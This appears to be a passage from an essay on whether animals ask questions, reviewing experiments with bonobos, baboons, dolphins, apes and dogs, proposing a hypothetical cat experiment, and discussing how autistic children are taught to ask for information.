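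Townrow and Krupenye tested three bonobos, Kanzi (aged 43), Nyota (25) and Teco (13), who also knew more than their partners but stood to gain by sharing what they knew. Kanzi had learned to use lexigrams when he was young.

Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups, while a human partner sat opposite behind a barrier. In 24 trials the barrier had a window, so the partner could see where the food went, and in another 24 it had no window. The experimenter then removed the barrier, and the partner waited for ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and said "Hmm, where is the…?", naming the food. The bonobo got the food if the partner found it.

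The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, when the partner hadn't seen where the food was. The odds of pointing were about 0.29 times as high for a partner who knew as for one who didn't, so a bonobo that pointed half the time for an ignorant partner would point only about 22% of the time for one who knew. The partner asked where the food was in both conditions, so his question alone doesn't explain the difference. Nyota also pointed more when an ignorant partner was at the table than when nobody was, which suggests that he was pointing for someone rather than just reaching for the food.

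The study tested only three bonobos. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild apes, told a reporter that at least two of them had communicated more with the ignorant partner (Michigan Public, 2025). She called the study a valuable contribution but would have liked to see it done with more individuals.

A more fundamental objection is that the bonobos may not have thought about the partner's ignorance at all. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, imagine being chained up in a dungeon with the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, we would bang on the window and point to the key without having any idea what he knew. Similarly, a bonobo may recognise that a partner who has seen the food will reveal it, but have no expectations about a partner who hasn't. It would then point to the food to improve its chances of getting it.

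Royka and Santos think that to show apes understand ignorance, researchers must find out whether apes expect ignorant people to behave in particular ways. For instance, an ape might expect someone who doesn't know where the food is to look for information, or be surprised if he found it on his first try among 50 hiding places. In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) still think it more likely that the bonobos expected their partner to fail, but they accept that their experiment alone can't rule out the alternative.

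Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers an explanation based on rewards. Before the test, the bonobos had learned that a partner who saw the food hidden would reveal it even if they did nothing. The trials with the window were almost the same as this training, so the bonobos had no reason to point. In the trials without the window, the partner had to guess among three cups, so a bonobo that didn't point would get the food only about a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning during the test, but this doesn't show what the bonobos had learned from the training.

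Tauzin prefers tasks that the animal has never practised. He and his colleagues gave apes a version of a task in which babies had adjusted their pointing to get around an obstacle. The apes also adjusted their pointing, but unlike the babies, they didn't do so more for a person who was ignorant or mistaken. Townrow and Krupenye reply that apes in experiments usually work with people who already know where the food is, so they may need some experience with a partner whose knowledge matters.

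Wild chimpanzees have had no such training. In 2012 Crockford and colleagues reported that chimpanzees that found a snake gave more warning calls around group members who didn't know about it than around those who did. But in the wild it is hard to separate what the others know from how they behave. A chimpanzee that hasn't noticed a snake walks towards it, which might alarm the caller. This is partly why Townrow and Krupenye wanted an experiment with nothing frightening in it.

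*Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* repeated the snake experiment with another subspecies of chimpanzee and with bonobos. Apes of both species generally called more readily if at least one of the others present didn't know about the snake. The paper takes no position on whether this means that apes attribute mental states to each other.

Even if all these apes did understand that their audience was ignorant, it wouldn't follow that they could consult someone better informed. Kanzi knew where the food was, so he could compare his partner's view of the table with his own and see what was missing. An asker in egocentric ignorance lacks the information herself, so she can't make that comparison, and she has to get information from her partner rather than provide it.

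Telling and asking also have different motives. A bonobo that points to food for a partner who doesn't know where it is is trying to change what the partner does, and it gets the food if this works. Its pointing can be a request for action that incidentally conveys information, as with the chimpanzees that pointed to a tool in Bullinger's experiment. An ape could be very good at telling people where to look without ever thinking to ask them where it should look.

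### Seeing and knowing

All these results depend on what another individual has seen, and some psychologists think the apes understand only this, or even less. The most sceptical view is that they respond only to what they can observe. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, describes a chimpanzee, Al, who can tell that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has a theory of mind, he infers that Bert sees the predator and therefore expects him to run away. But Al could expect the same thing without any idea of seeing, if he has learned that animals in this position run away.

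Krupenye and Call describe how a subordinate in the food contests may have learned that others go after food in their line of gaze, without understanding that they see it. Many researchers think it is simpler to suppose that apes understand seeing than to propose a separate rule for every experiment they pass. Heyes is not persuaded by appeals to simplicity and wants an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

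Her idea became known as the goggles experiment. An ape tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets people wearing them. From the outside, the goggles differ only in an arbitrary feature such as colour, and the ape has never seen how anyone behaves in them. If it acts as though only one of the people can see, it must be drawing on its own experience of wearing the goggles.

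Karg (2015) used objects instead of goggles. The chimpanzees first learned from close up that they could see through one object and not another, although both looked opaque in the test. They used this experience when competing with a person for food but not to work out where a person was looking, so they again succeeded only in competition. That success is hard to explain by rules about lines of gaze, because the lines were the same in both cases.

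Experiments on false belief have used the same idea. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tracked the gaze of apes watching a person who had gone behind a barrier while someone else moved an object. Apes that had found such a barrier opaque looked towards the place where he had last seen the object, as if they expected him to search there. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* reports that apes also helped a person differently depending on whether his belief was true or false. Heyes suggested that low-level effects on attention explained an earlier result of this kind, but in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) found that apes did not show the same anticipatory looking when shapes replaced the people. However, apes failed the false-belief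 tests of Kaminski and Krachun. They also failed Call and Tomasello's test in *A nonverbal false belief task*, in which a helper marked the container that she believed held the reward. Apes may understand false beliefs in some situations, but to ask a question an animal only needs to distinguish those who know the answer from those who don't.

On a less sceptical view, apes understand seeing but do not represent knowledge. A chimpanzee would keep track of who has seen what, and expect each individual to act accordingly. This would account for nearly everything the chimpanzees did in the food contests. To distinguish this from an understanding of knowledge, researchers need cases in which someone knows without having seen, or has seen but doesn't know.

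Phillips and colleagues list several cases of knowing without seeing. Chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys draw the same conclusions about others from what those others can hear as from what they can see. There is also evidence that chimpanzees and macaques recognise when others can work something out. Suppose Ann looks into the right-hand box and finds it empty. She now knows the food is in the left-hand box, though she has never seen it there. A cat that expected her to go straight to the left-hand box would be keeping track of more than what she had seen.

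In a 2019 study by Horschler, Santos and MacLean, monkeys watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two containers. A screen then blocked her view while either the fruit came out and went back in, or the container lifted off the fruit and came down again. Everything ended up where it had been, so her belief about the fruit's location was true in both cases. The monkeys still expected her to reach for the fruit in the right place after the container had moved, but not after the fruit had moved.

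*Actual Knowledge* presents this as evidence that monkeys represent knowledge and not true belief, since a person who is right only because the fruit happened to go back doesn't know where it is. But monkeys could produce the same result by keeping a simple record of what the person has seen, if they delete the entry for an object whenever it moves while she can't see it. The experiment is better evidence that monkeys don't understand belief than that they understand knowledge.

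Egocentric ignorance is a more promising way to separate the two views, because an animal can't record that someone has seen the food in the left-hand box if the animal itself doesn't know the food is there. But it could still record that the person was watching when the food went in. The cat could then go to Bob because Bob had been watching Ann, much as an ape might trust a competitor's reach if the competitor had watched the food being hidden.

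Such a cat would usually choose whom to approach as well as one that understood knowledge, because people who watch food go into a box usually know where it is, but it would make mistakes when they no longer knew. Suppose Bob watches Ann hide the food and then leaves. While he is gone, Ann moves it several times, and the cat can't see which box she is using. When Bob came back, a cat that only remembered who had watched the first hiding would still go to him, but one that understood knowledge would go to Ann.

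## Whether natural calls and gestures work as questions

An animal that can't work out who knows where the food is might still have a call that gets others to reveal it. The animal might not have to understand its questions, just as fireflies don't have to understand their flashes. So the dispute is also about whether any species has a natural signal whose function is to get information from others.

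If a call or gesture works as a question, the response that satisfies the caller should vary with some fact the caller doesn't know. A cat that meows to request food is satisfied by food every day, but if the meow means "which box is the food in?", pointing left satisfies the cat on some days and pointing right on others. An observer can look for this pattern in a wild animal's calls without knowing what they mean.

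### Baboon contact barks

When baboons in Botswana's Okavango Delta move through woodland, females and juveniles often give loud barks that carry up to 500 metres. Several baboons tend to bark at around the same time, so it can seem at first that one is asking "Where are you?" and the rest are answering "Over here". Poliva interpreted the calls of separated primate mothers and infants as the same question.

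*Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes a test of this impression. Over three months, Cheney, Seyfarth and their colleagues collected almost 2,000 barks from 23 adult females whom they could tell apart. The barks did cluster, with 92% following another bark within five minutes. If the previous caller had been random, 96% should have followed another female's bark, since 22 of the 23 possible callers were other females, and 4% should have followed the caller's own. In fact, 74% followed another female's bark and 66% followed the caller's own, with many following both. Even close relatives didn't answer each other more often than chance would predict. The clusters arose mainly because a female who barked once was likely to bark several times.

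The researchers then played females a recording of their mother, daughter or sister barking. In 36 trials with 18 females, the listener barked within five minutes only 19% of the time, and unrelated females nearby never did. Those who barked were mostly in the last third of the moving group, or had no other female within 25 metres.

Cheney and Seyfarth conclude that a female baboon barks because she risks losing the group, not because another baboon needs to know where it is. Females with many others nearby could have helped a lost relative by barking, but they usually stayed silent.

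This is good evidence that bears on answering, but weaker evidence on asking. A lost baboon might bark to find out where the others are even if they seldom tell her, just as Ann can ask Bob for her keys when he has never seen them. Some of the figures fit this reading. Another female's bark reveals where part of the group is, so a baboon who is asking should go quiet when she hears one, and 22 of the 23 females did bark less after other females' barks than expected by chance. But we would expect the same result if each female simply barked in bursts whenever she fell behind. The playbacks don't help much either, because we would need to know how often the stragglers barked when no relative had called.

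A more serious problem is that barking does so little to produce answers. A lost baboon can learn where the others are by listening for those barking anyway. If her own bark rarely prompts a call from a baboon that would otherwise have stayed quiet, it is hard to see how the bark's function could be to get information.

Infants' barks do get a response. *Proximate factors mediating "contact" calls in adult female baboons* reports that mothers recognised their own infants' barks and were often strongly motivated to find them. Mother and infant reunited because the mother sometimes went to fetch the infant, not because they coordinated their calls. An infant that barks until its mother arrives wants the same thing every time, wherever she is, so its bark is closer to "come and get me" than to "where are you?"

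Baboons also grunt at close range in a way that looks like asking permission. Cheney and Seyfarth's team watched 2,698 approaches by a female to one of lower rank. The higher-ranking female grunted in 23% of them, and she was more likely to go on to groom the other female or handle her infant if she had grunted. Cheney and Seyfarth think it more likely that the grunting female is in a friendly mood than that she is asking permission, and that the other has learned that females who grunt seldom attack. If so, the listener gets information from the grunt but gives none back.

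They found the same one-sidedness in other monkeys. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys give travel calls mainly when they themselves are moving or about to move, and vervet monkeys keep giving alarm calls long after the whole group has seen the predator and reached safety. In a later review, *Signalers and Receivers in Animal Communication*, Seyfarth and Cheney say that natural selection favours callers who affect what listeners do and listeners who get information from calls. This leaves room for questions, since making a listener call back is one way to affect what it does. But it also suggests that questions might be rare because an animal can learn a great deal by listening to others that call for their own reasons.

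### The dolphins' "query" whistle

Bottlenose dolphins have more need to call to each other, because they often live in murky water. Each dolphin has its own signature whistle, which works rather like a name. In *How dolphins communicate*, Sayigh (2026) compares the whistle to announcing "I'm over here!" to someone who can't see you.

Laela Sayigh, a biologist at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, has studied the dolphins near Sarasota, Florida, since the mid-1980s. About 170 live there, and researchers know the age, sex and mother of almost every one. They record the dolphins with underwater microphones attached with suction cups, during brief health checks and while the animals swim freely.

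About half of the whistles these dolphins make are not signature whistles, according to WHOI's *Researchers awarded for identifying first evidence of possible language-like communication in dolphins* (2025). Sayigh's team used to think these other whistles were more or less random, but it has now identified 22 types that more than one dolphin uses. The two that have attracted most attention are called NSWA and NSWB (NSW stands for "non-signature whistle"). At least 25 dolphins have produced NSWA, which the team thinks may be an alarm. At least 35 have produced NSWB, which the team has proposed is a "query".

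*Do these Florida dolphins have a language?* (Kemeny, 2025) reports that Sayigh first noticed NSWB, a whistle with an unusual flat tone in the middle, around 2017. Her team was playing whistles to dolphins to test whether they recognise each other's voices, and different dolphins kept responding with the same whistle. She told EcoWatch that the dolphins probably didn't expect to hear these playbacks in that situation. Later, the team played two closely bonded males their own signature whistles while the pair were swimming together, and heard NSWB in reply. The researchers jokingly called it the "WTF" whistle. Sayigh suggested that dolphins may produce it when something unexpected happens, "perhaps as a way of inquiring what it is."

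The team then played the whistles to free-swimming dolphins and filmed them from drones. Sayigh, Janik and colleagues (2024), in *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, give these results:

| Whistle played | Trials | What the dolphin did |
|---|---|---|
| Its own signature whistle | 21 | Approached in 76% of the trials in which the team could see its response |
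| NSWA, the proposed alarm | 8 | Moved away in all six of the trials in which the team could see its response |
| NSWB, the proposed query | 8 | Responded in various ways, depending on its age and sex |

In two playback trials, the dolphin itself produced NSWB. The result for the alarm whistle, NSWA, became less clear as the work went on. In a longer paper with the same title, Sayigh, Jensen and colleagues report only that most responses to NSWA were negative. They also note that dolphins responded more strongly to louder playbacks. Jason Bruck, a biologist outside the team, told Kemeny that a dolphin might swim away from a whistle because it was alarming, offensive or just too loud.

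Sayigh and colleagues say that a query should get different responses from different dolphins, since males, for example, might be keener to explore something strange than females with calves. This is a reasonable prediction, but plenty of other calls would also affect males and mothers differently, and eight trials leave very few dolphins of each age and sex. Sayigh told EcoWatch that the varied responses could support a variety of functions. The variation is also weak evidence of a question because replies to a question should depend on the answer, and nobody has shown that the dolphins' responses depended on anything the whistler might have wanted to know.

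She has since described NSWB more as an exclamation. In autumn 2025 she told the radio station CAI, for its report *Talk to the animals?*, that the dolphins seemed to be "sort of expressing surprise", and compared the whistle to "what was that?" Her essay of March 2026 says that one shared whistle "might be an expression of surprise", since dolphins produce it when they hear something unexpected, and doesn't call it a query. It also says that her experiments so far give no reason to expect a uniform response to any of the shared whistles. The playbacks are continuing. WHOI's *One researcher, 15,000 whistles* describes a research assistant who classified about 15,000 whistles in five months, more than a third of them non-signature whistles, whose meanings are still unknown.

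"What was that?" can be a question or an exclamation in English too, but the exclamation comes from surprise and the question from not knowing. Someone who drops a plate may cry out although she knows what made the noise. Someone who hears footsteps in a flat she shares may call "Who's there?" without being surprised. The two males tested with the boat's loudspeaker had reason both to be surprised and to wonder, because they heard whistles they couldn't have expected and couldn't easily explain. Dolphins' responses to a surprising but familiar sound, or to an unsurprising sound they can't identify, would be more informative.

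Knowing what makes a dolphin stop making NSWB would help even more. If NSWB is a query, a dolphin should direct it at companions, stop sooner when one of them does something that reveals what the noise was, and then act accordingly. A dolphin that is merely surprised should stop once the surprise has worn off, whatever its companions do. In Oceanus' *Whistle! Chirp! Squeak! What does it mean?* (2025), Sayigh says that young dolphins on their own don't whistle "just to themselves", which suggests their whistles are usually for others to hear. But an expression of surprise may be for others too, since it can make them more alert.

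Playing NSWB to dolphins is therefore an indirect test of whether it is a question. If the whistle means "What was that?", a dolphin that hears it from a loudspeaker couldn't answer, because it doesn't know what the whistler is supposed to have heard. Following the dolphin that whistles would give better evidence.

Dolphins sometimes copy each other's signature whistles, and these copies may be a better candidate for a question. Sayigh compares copying a whistle to calling someone by name. In 2013, Stephanie King and Vincent Janik reported that wild dolphins called back when they heard a copy of their own whistle. A dolphin that has lost a companion could therefore copy the companion's whistle to find out where it is. The call picks out one addressee, which neither the baboons' barks nor NSWB seems to do, and the direction of the reply depends on where the companion has gone.

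The copied whistle might instead mean "come here". The Sarasota dolphins usually approached when they heard their own whistles, and if callers want that response, the copy is a request for action. The test for a dog that presses "where" and "dad" would work here too. If the companion whistles back from a distance but doesn't come, a caller that wanted to know the companion's location should stop calling, while one that wanted company should keep calling.

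### What ape gestures ask for

When great apes gesture, they allow for the other ape's attention, wait for a response, and persist if none comes, which would suit asking very well. Schel, Bono and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional gestural communication amongst red-capped mangabeys (Cercocebus torquatus)*, review this evidence and report that some monkeys do the same. They filmed 17 captive mangabeys and found all these signs of intention in 20 of the 21 kinds of movement examined. So a good many primates can direct a signal at one individual and keep going until they are satisfied.

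To work out what a gesture means, researchers look for the response that makes the gesturing animal stop. They call this the "apparently satisfactory outcome". For instance, an ape's loud scratching counts as a request for grooming if it stops once another ape starts to groom. In 2014, Catherine Hobaiter and Richard Byrne used this method to catalogue the gestures of wild chimpanzees in Uganda. Most of the meanings they found were requests for action, such as "climb on me", "move away" and "stop that".

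This method could make a question hard to recognise. Suppose one chimpanzee gestures to find out where another has been eating figs, and the second sets off towards the tree. The first stops gesturing and follows, so an observer would record the meaning as "travel with me". On another day, the second might respond to the same gesture by looking up into the branches, and the observer would record a different meaning. Apes are known to use the same gesture for several purposes, so researchers might mistake a questioning gesture for one with a loose meaning. To identify it as a question, they would have to record what the gesturing chimpanzee knew beforehand as well as what satisfied it.

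Still, apes probably haven't been asking each other questions without anyone noticing. A chimpanzee that often wanted to be told things would often stop gesturing as soon as its partner looked or moved somewhere, then go there by itself. People who spend years watching for the outcomes that satisfy apes should have seen this. The catalogue is better evidence that apes rarely ask each other questions than that they never do.

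The same studies also rule out one explanation for the lack of questions, that apes merely broadcast their signals and cannot address anyone. A chimpanzee that can get a particular companion to groom it, and can try again when the companion ignores it, has most of what it would need to get that companion to show it something. Perhaps it has no wish to be shown, or no reason to expect the companion to oblige, as Tomasello's account of ape communication would suggest.

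### Dogs that show people where food is

Dogs are good at getting people to look at things. A dog that can't reach its ball may look at its owner, then at the shelf where the ball is, then back at its owner. The owner can easily tell what the dog wants, but it is not obvious that the dog adjusts its behavior to what the owner knows.

Virányi and colleagues (2006) found that dogs more often indicated a toy's location when their owners didn't know it. But the owners who knew had also played with the toy and helped to hide it, so the dogs may have been more excited when their owners hadn't taken part. *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues, 2025) removed this difference. An experimenter put a piece of sausage in one of three boxes that hung too high for the dog to reach. The owner either stood silently by the door and watched or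 waited outside where she couldn't see. She then sat in a chair for a minute without speaking to the dog or touching it before looking for the sausage.

The 21 dogs showed their owners the right box more often when the owners had missed the hiding. They didn't look at the boxes more often overall, so excitement at the owner's return probably doesn't explain the difference. But Heberlein and colleagues accept that the dogs may have followed a rule from everyday life, such as showing more to people who were away when something important happened.

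In their second experiment, 23 dogs first learned that one woman would give them sausage while another would eat it herself. The dogs later showed the right box more often to the generous woman and the empty boxes more often to the greedy one. Most of the dogs that showed the greedy woman an empty box favoured one empty box over the others, which could have misled her. Everyday habits are hard to credit for this, since few dogs can have met a stranger who eats the food they point out. Hunger is also a poor explanation, because the dogs got nothing from the greedy woman wherever she looked. Heberlein and colleagues suggest that the dogs may have disliked seeing her get the sausage when they couldn't have it.

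The dogs weren't asking a question, whatever they understood. They knew where the sausage was and the person didn't, just as the chimpanzees that gave more warning calls knew about a snake that others hadn't noticed. If anyone in the experiment asked a question, it was the owner, who asked the dog during the practice sessions to identify a box with food in it. When the dog looked from her face to the box, it was answering her and requesting that she take the sausage down.

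Dogs don't seem particularly interested in answering for its own sake, either. In 2011, Kaminski and colleagues tested dogs with objects that only people had a use for. The dogs showed their owners where the objects were, but didn't distinguish the ones their owners needed from the ones they didn't. The researchers concluded that the dogs were obeying instructions rather than trying to be informative.

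A dog that wanted to know something could use the same looks. If it had not seen the food hidden, it might look at an owner who had, then at the boxes, then back at the owner. That would be like pressing the buttons for "where" and "dad". Heberlein's dogs had no reason to do this, because the experimenter made sure they were always watching when the sausage went into the box.

### Taking information without asking for it

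Apes learn from others' gaze without giving any signal, as the cat did when it followed its owner's glance to the cupboard. They will move to see behind a barrier when a person looks behind it, so they are not just copying her head movement. In 2005, Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello reported that all great ape species follow gaze in this way, and that apes sometimes look back at the person's face when they find nothing of interest.

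This second look is the part that resembles a question. An ape that looks at an empty ceiling and then back at the person seems to be wondering what she is looking at, and it may well be in the kind of questioning state that Carruthers describes. But it is only checking her gaze again, as it might look into a tube again, and doing so would make just as much sense if she were a statue. To ask her what she was looking at, the ape would have to look back in order to get her to do something, such as point.

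A dog that meets something strange often looks at its owner. In an experiment that Isabella Merola, Emanuela Prato-Previde and Sarah Marshall-Pescini published in 2012, dogs came across an electric fan with ribbons attached, and 83% of them looked at the fan and then at their owners. The owners responded either happily or fearfully. Their faces and voices had little effect on the dogs' behavior, but when the owners walked up to the fan or moved away from it, the dogs tended to do the same.

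Psychologists call this social referencing when babies do it, and it is much closer to asking than following someone's gaze is. The dog has met something it doesn't understand, and it turns to a particular person who might help. If a one-year-old looked from a strange toy to her mother, many people would say she was asking whether it was safe. But the look could also be an appeal for comfort or protection, which an owner could give without conveying anything about the fan. And a dog that only wants to see how its owner is reacting doesn't need to prompt her, since she will react to the fan anyway. The case for calling the look a question would be stronger if the dog kept looking at an owner who stayed blank, or nudged her, and stopped once she had made it clear whether the fan was dangerous. The owners' expressions would also have to affect the dogs' behavior more than they did in this experiment,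 because an animal that asks a question should make some use of the reply.

Young orangutans bring their faces close to food that another orangutan, usually their mother, is handling, and watch intently. Researchers call this peering. Caroline Schuppli and colleagues reported in 2016 that young wild orangutans in Sumatra peered more when the skill they were watching was more complex, and that after peering they were more likely to practise with the same kind of object. This suggests that they peer to learn, though they may also be hoping for some of the food.

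Peering would count as a request for information if the young orangutan leaned in to get its mother to show it something, for instance because she had learned to respond by slowing down or turning the fruit towards it. But a young orangutan can learn how to open a fruit by watching its mother eat, and it would learn just as much if she never noticed it.

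## How an experiment could show that an animal asks

A young orangutan has little need to ask its mother about food, because she opens fruit in front of it every day. To test whether an animal can ask, researchers have to create a situation in which it wants to know something it can easily learn only from somebody else.

In 1972, Premack and Premack suggested withholding a chimpanzee's daily food to see whether it would ask a question. They thought an animal that had learned about gaps in sentences might ask about a gap in its routine.

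Suppose someone had tried this with Sarah, and she had written "My food is ?" when her food did not arrive. She would have been hungry, probably upset, and unaware of where the food was, and any of these might have led her to put up words that had worked before. Getting the food would also have satisfied her whether she was asking for it or about it. Her trainers would have needed to compare this with days when the food was just as late but she could see it on a shelf outside her cage. If she had written "My food is ?" on those days too, she would probably have been demanding the food rather than asking where it was.

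### Three boxes and four conditions

A better experiment would separately vary what the animal knows and what its partner knows. Suppose Bob hides food in one of three boxes, each with a flap the cat can push open. When the cat opens one box, the other two lock. In half the trials the cat watches Bob hide the food, and in the other half a screen blocks its view of the boxes. Ann sits nearby, where the cat can always see her. She watches Bob in half the trials of each kind and faces the wall in the rest.

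Bob hides food in one of three boxes without letting the cat see which. The cat can open the boxes by itself, so it doesn't need Ann to do anything for it, but if it has to guess, it will choose the right box only a third of the time. When the cat meows at Ann before opening a box, she points to the right one if she saw Bob hide the food, and shrugs if she didn't. Until the cat meows, she looks only at the cat, because a glance at the right box would show it where the food is.

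We would first measure how often the cat signals to Ann before it opens a box. The table shows the percentage of trials in which we might expect this under four explanations of the cat's behaviour. The numbers are invented.

| Who saw the hiding | Begging | Agitation when uncertain | Attraction to informed people | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ann | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Neither | 50 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
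| Both | 50 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Only the cat | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A begging cat meows because there is food about and Ann often feeds it, so its meowing doesn't depend on who saw what. An agitated cat meows whenever it doesn't know where the food is. A cat attracted to informed people meows at Ann whenever she has been watching, perhaps because people who have been watching food often hand it over. A cat that asks, and keeps track of who knows, meows often only when Ann can tell it something it doesn't know.

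We can capture this pattern in a single number, which statisticians call an interaction. It is the difference Ann's knowledge makes when the cat is ignorant, minus the difference it makes when the cat knows:

(only Ann − neither) − (both − only the cat)

For the asking cat this is (60 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 50 percentage points. For the cat that is attracted to informed people it is (60 − 10) − (60 − 10) = 0, and it is also 0 for the other two.

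A cat that isn't asking could also signal most when only Ann saw the hiding, so that result alone would not show asking. Suppose a cat signals in 10% of trials when only the cat saw the hiding, and that uncertainty and an informed partner each add 25 points. It will signal in 60% of trials when only Ann saw the hiding, as the asking cat does, but in 35% when neither or both did. The interaction is then (60 − 35) − (35 − 10) = 0.

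A positive interaction could still mislead us. If an informed partner doubles the cat's rate of signalling and uncertainty triples it, the four rates might be 60, 30, 20 and 10, in the order of the table. The interaction is then 20 points, even though the cat is only agitated and attracted to informed people. So we should also check that the last three rates are all low and about equal.

Real results would be less tidy. Suppose the cat does 40 trials in each condition and signals in 26 (65%) when only Ann saw the hiding, 10 (25%) when neither did, 8 (20%) when both did and 6 (15%) when only the cat did. The interaction is then (65 − 25) − (20 − 15) = 35 percentage points. If the trials are independent, its standard error is about 13 points, and chance alone would produce an interaction this far from zero less than once in 100 experiments. If uncertainty and an informed partner multiplied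 each other's effects, we would expect the cat to signal in about 33% of the trials in which only Ann saw the hiding, rather than 65%. But that estimate depends on a few signals in the other conditions, so more trials would be worthwhile.

### Whether the animal uses the answer

The table also leaves out one kind of asker. On Carruthers's view, a cat can ask Ann where the food is without considering whether she knows. Such a cat would signal whenever it didn't know where the food was, so it would signal at the same rates as the agitated cat. To tell the two cats apart, we have to see what each does with the answer.

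A cat that wants to know where the food is should open the box Ann points to. Suppose it does so in 17 of the 26 trials in which it asks and she knows where the food is. A cat that guessed would be right in eight or nine of them on average, and would get 17 or more right less than once in 1,000 experiments. But the cat might be smelling the food, so we should check that it finds the food no more than one time in three when neither it nor Ann saw where the food was hidden.

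The cat should also stop signalling once Ann has pointed to the food. A cat that only wanted her attention would stop too, so in some trials she could stroke it and talk to it without pointing. That should satisfy a cat that wanted attention, but one that wanted to know where the food was should meow again or give up and guess.

This second measure would not be enough by itself, because an animal can use information that it never asked for. A cat that has learned to follow pointing will go to the right box whether its earlier meow was a question or a complaint.

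An ape might also ask and then fail to understand the answer, since apes often struggle to understand pointing. Melis and Rossano describe an experiment in which one chimpanzee could see where a tool was and sometimes stomped or banged the mesh near it. Its partner had to choose between two hiding places, but chose quickly and ignored the signals. In a later experiment, the chimpanzee that could see the tools also held the key to the hiding place, so its partner had to interact with it before choosing. The partners then used its signals, and they also followed a person's pointing in 80% of trials. When an experimenter left the key beside the right place, with no other chimpanzee present, the chimpanzees choosing did no better than chance.

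It would therefore be sensible to check before the test that the animal can follow Ann's pointing, and to place the boxes so that it has to pass her to reach them. Otherwise we might conclude that the animal had no question when it had only failed to understand the reply.

### A new way for Ann to know

A cat that passed on both measures could still have learned to do so from rewards. Over 160 trials, it might learn that when the screen is up and Ann's chair faces the boxes, meowing makes her point, and going where she points leads to food. It might also learn that meowing gets it nothing when she faces the wall, and that it can go straight to the food when the screen is down. Such a cat would produce a large interaction, use the answers and then fall silent, without any idea that Ann knows something.

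We can test for this by changing how Ann finds out where the food is. She faces the wall while Bob hides the food behind the screen. She then goes behind the screen, and the cat sees her lift the lid of each box and look in. In other trials, she wipes each lid with a cloth without opening it. The screen hides the insides of the boxes from the cat throughout. A cat that has learned only about the chair should signal equally in both kinds of trial, since the chair faced the wall in both. A cat that understands what Ann knows should signal more after she has looked inside the boxes.

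The first trial of each kind matters most, because after that the cat can learn that Ann points correctly when she has opened the boxes. One cat's first trials could easily come out right by luck, so it would be better to test 40 cats once each, half with a partner who looks and half with one who wipes. It would also help if Ann worked out the answer by finding two of the boxes empty.

A sceptic can always suggest that the cat has learned a broader rule, perhaps by noticing over the years that people who lift lids are helpful. But the rule has to become broader with each new sign that the cat responds to correctly at the first attempt. A rule that covered watching, looking under lids and working things out by elimination would be hard to distinguish from an understanding of what Ann knows.

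If the cat failed with every new sign, its earlier signals might still be questions of the kind Carruthers describes. The cat would have learned to recognise a few situations in which Ann can help, as someone might learn to ask at the desk marked "Information" without thinking about the clerk's mind.

### Teaching children to ask

Behaviour analysts, who study how circumstances and rewards affect what people and animals do, have often used a method like the Premacks' with children. They call a request a "mand", B. F. Skinner's term, as when a hungry child says "cookie" and gets one. In a mand for information, such as "Where is my truck?", the reward is the listener's answer.

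Most of this research is with autistic children who rarely or never ask questions. *The use of conditioned motivating operations (CMOs) in mand training* (Ban and McGill, 2023) reviews 61 studies in which researchers taught such children to request things or information by arranging for them to need something. The most common method was to hide an item. Typically, an adult prompts the child to say "Where is it?", tells the child where the item is, and gradually stops prompting. Across all kinds of request, the training had medium to strong effects for 66% of the children.

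A child who has learned the words of a question might say them out of habit. Alqunaysi's *Teaching Mands for Information About Location by Using “Where” and “Which”* describes two studies in which children learned to ask where things were. The children asked about items they didn't like as well as ones they did, so it was unclear whether wanting an item affected their asking. Other researchers taught children to ask when they lacked information but never tested whether they would also ask when they had it. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *A systematic review of mands for information*, a 2022 review by Cengher and colleagues found 32 studies of such questions, most of which had no control condition.

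The better studies alternate between the two situations. In one, which behaviour analysts call an establishing operation, the child needs the information. In the other, an abolishing operation, an adult has already supplied it. Similarly, a person is more likely to ask for water when thirsty than after a long drink. *Mands for information using “who?” and “which?”* (2014) reports that three autistic children learned to ask these questions only when they needed the information, and then used the answers to get an item they wanted. In *Teaching mands for information using 'when' to children with autism*, Landa, Hansen and Shillingsburg (2017) taught three children to ask "when?" with similar success.

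So words a child learned through prompts and rewards can come to work as a question. The same could be true of the words Lana and Alex learned through training.

However, these studies usually vary only what the child knows. They correspond to the rows of the table in which Ann saw the hiding, where the agitated cat and the asking cat have the same rates. The children used the answers, so agitation alone is an unlikely explanation, but they could have asked without thinking about what the adult knew.

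Two other results suggest that some of the children didn't at first consider this, or didn't act on it. In the 2014 study, a child who asked who had an item would go to the person named but wouldn't repeat the request. Outside an experiment, that person probably wouldn't know what the child wanted, according to the abstract in May Institute's *Dr. M. Alice Shillingsburg Co-authors Article in The Analysis of Verbal Behavior* (2018). In a follow-up with four children, three who didn't repeat the request at first did so after teaching. They may have known all along that the adult needed to be told, but found that going to the adult was enough.

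In *Teaching children with autism spectrum disorder to ask “where” questions*, Carnett, Ingvarsson and colleagues (2019) worked with children who used a device that spoke for them, rather like the buttons people give to dogs. Three children learned to ask where an item was but did not transfer the question to something new. In a second experiment, two children were successfully taught to try someone else when the first person didn't give them the information. If a cat went from Ann to Bob after Ann shrugged, without being trained to, it would be doing something these children had to learn.

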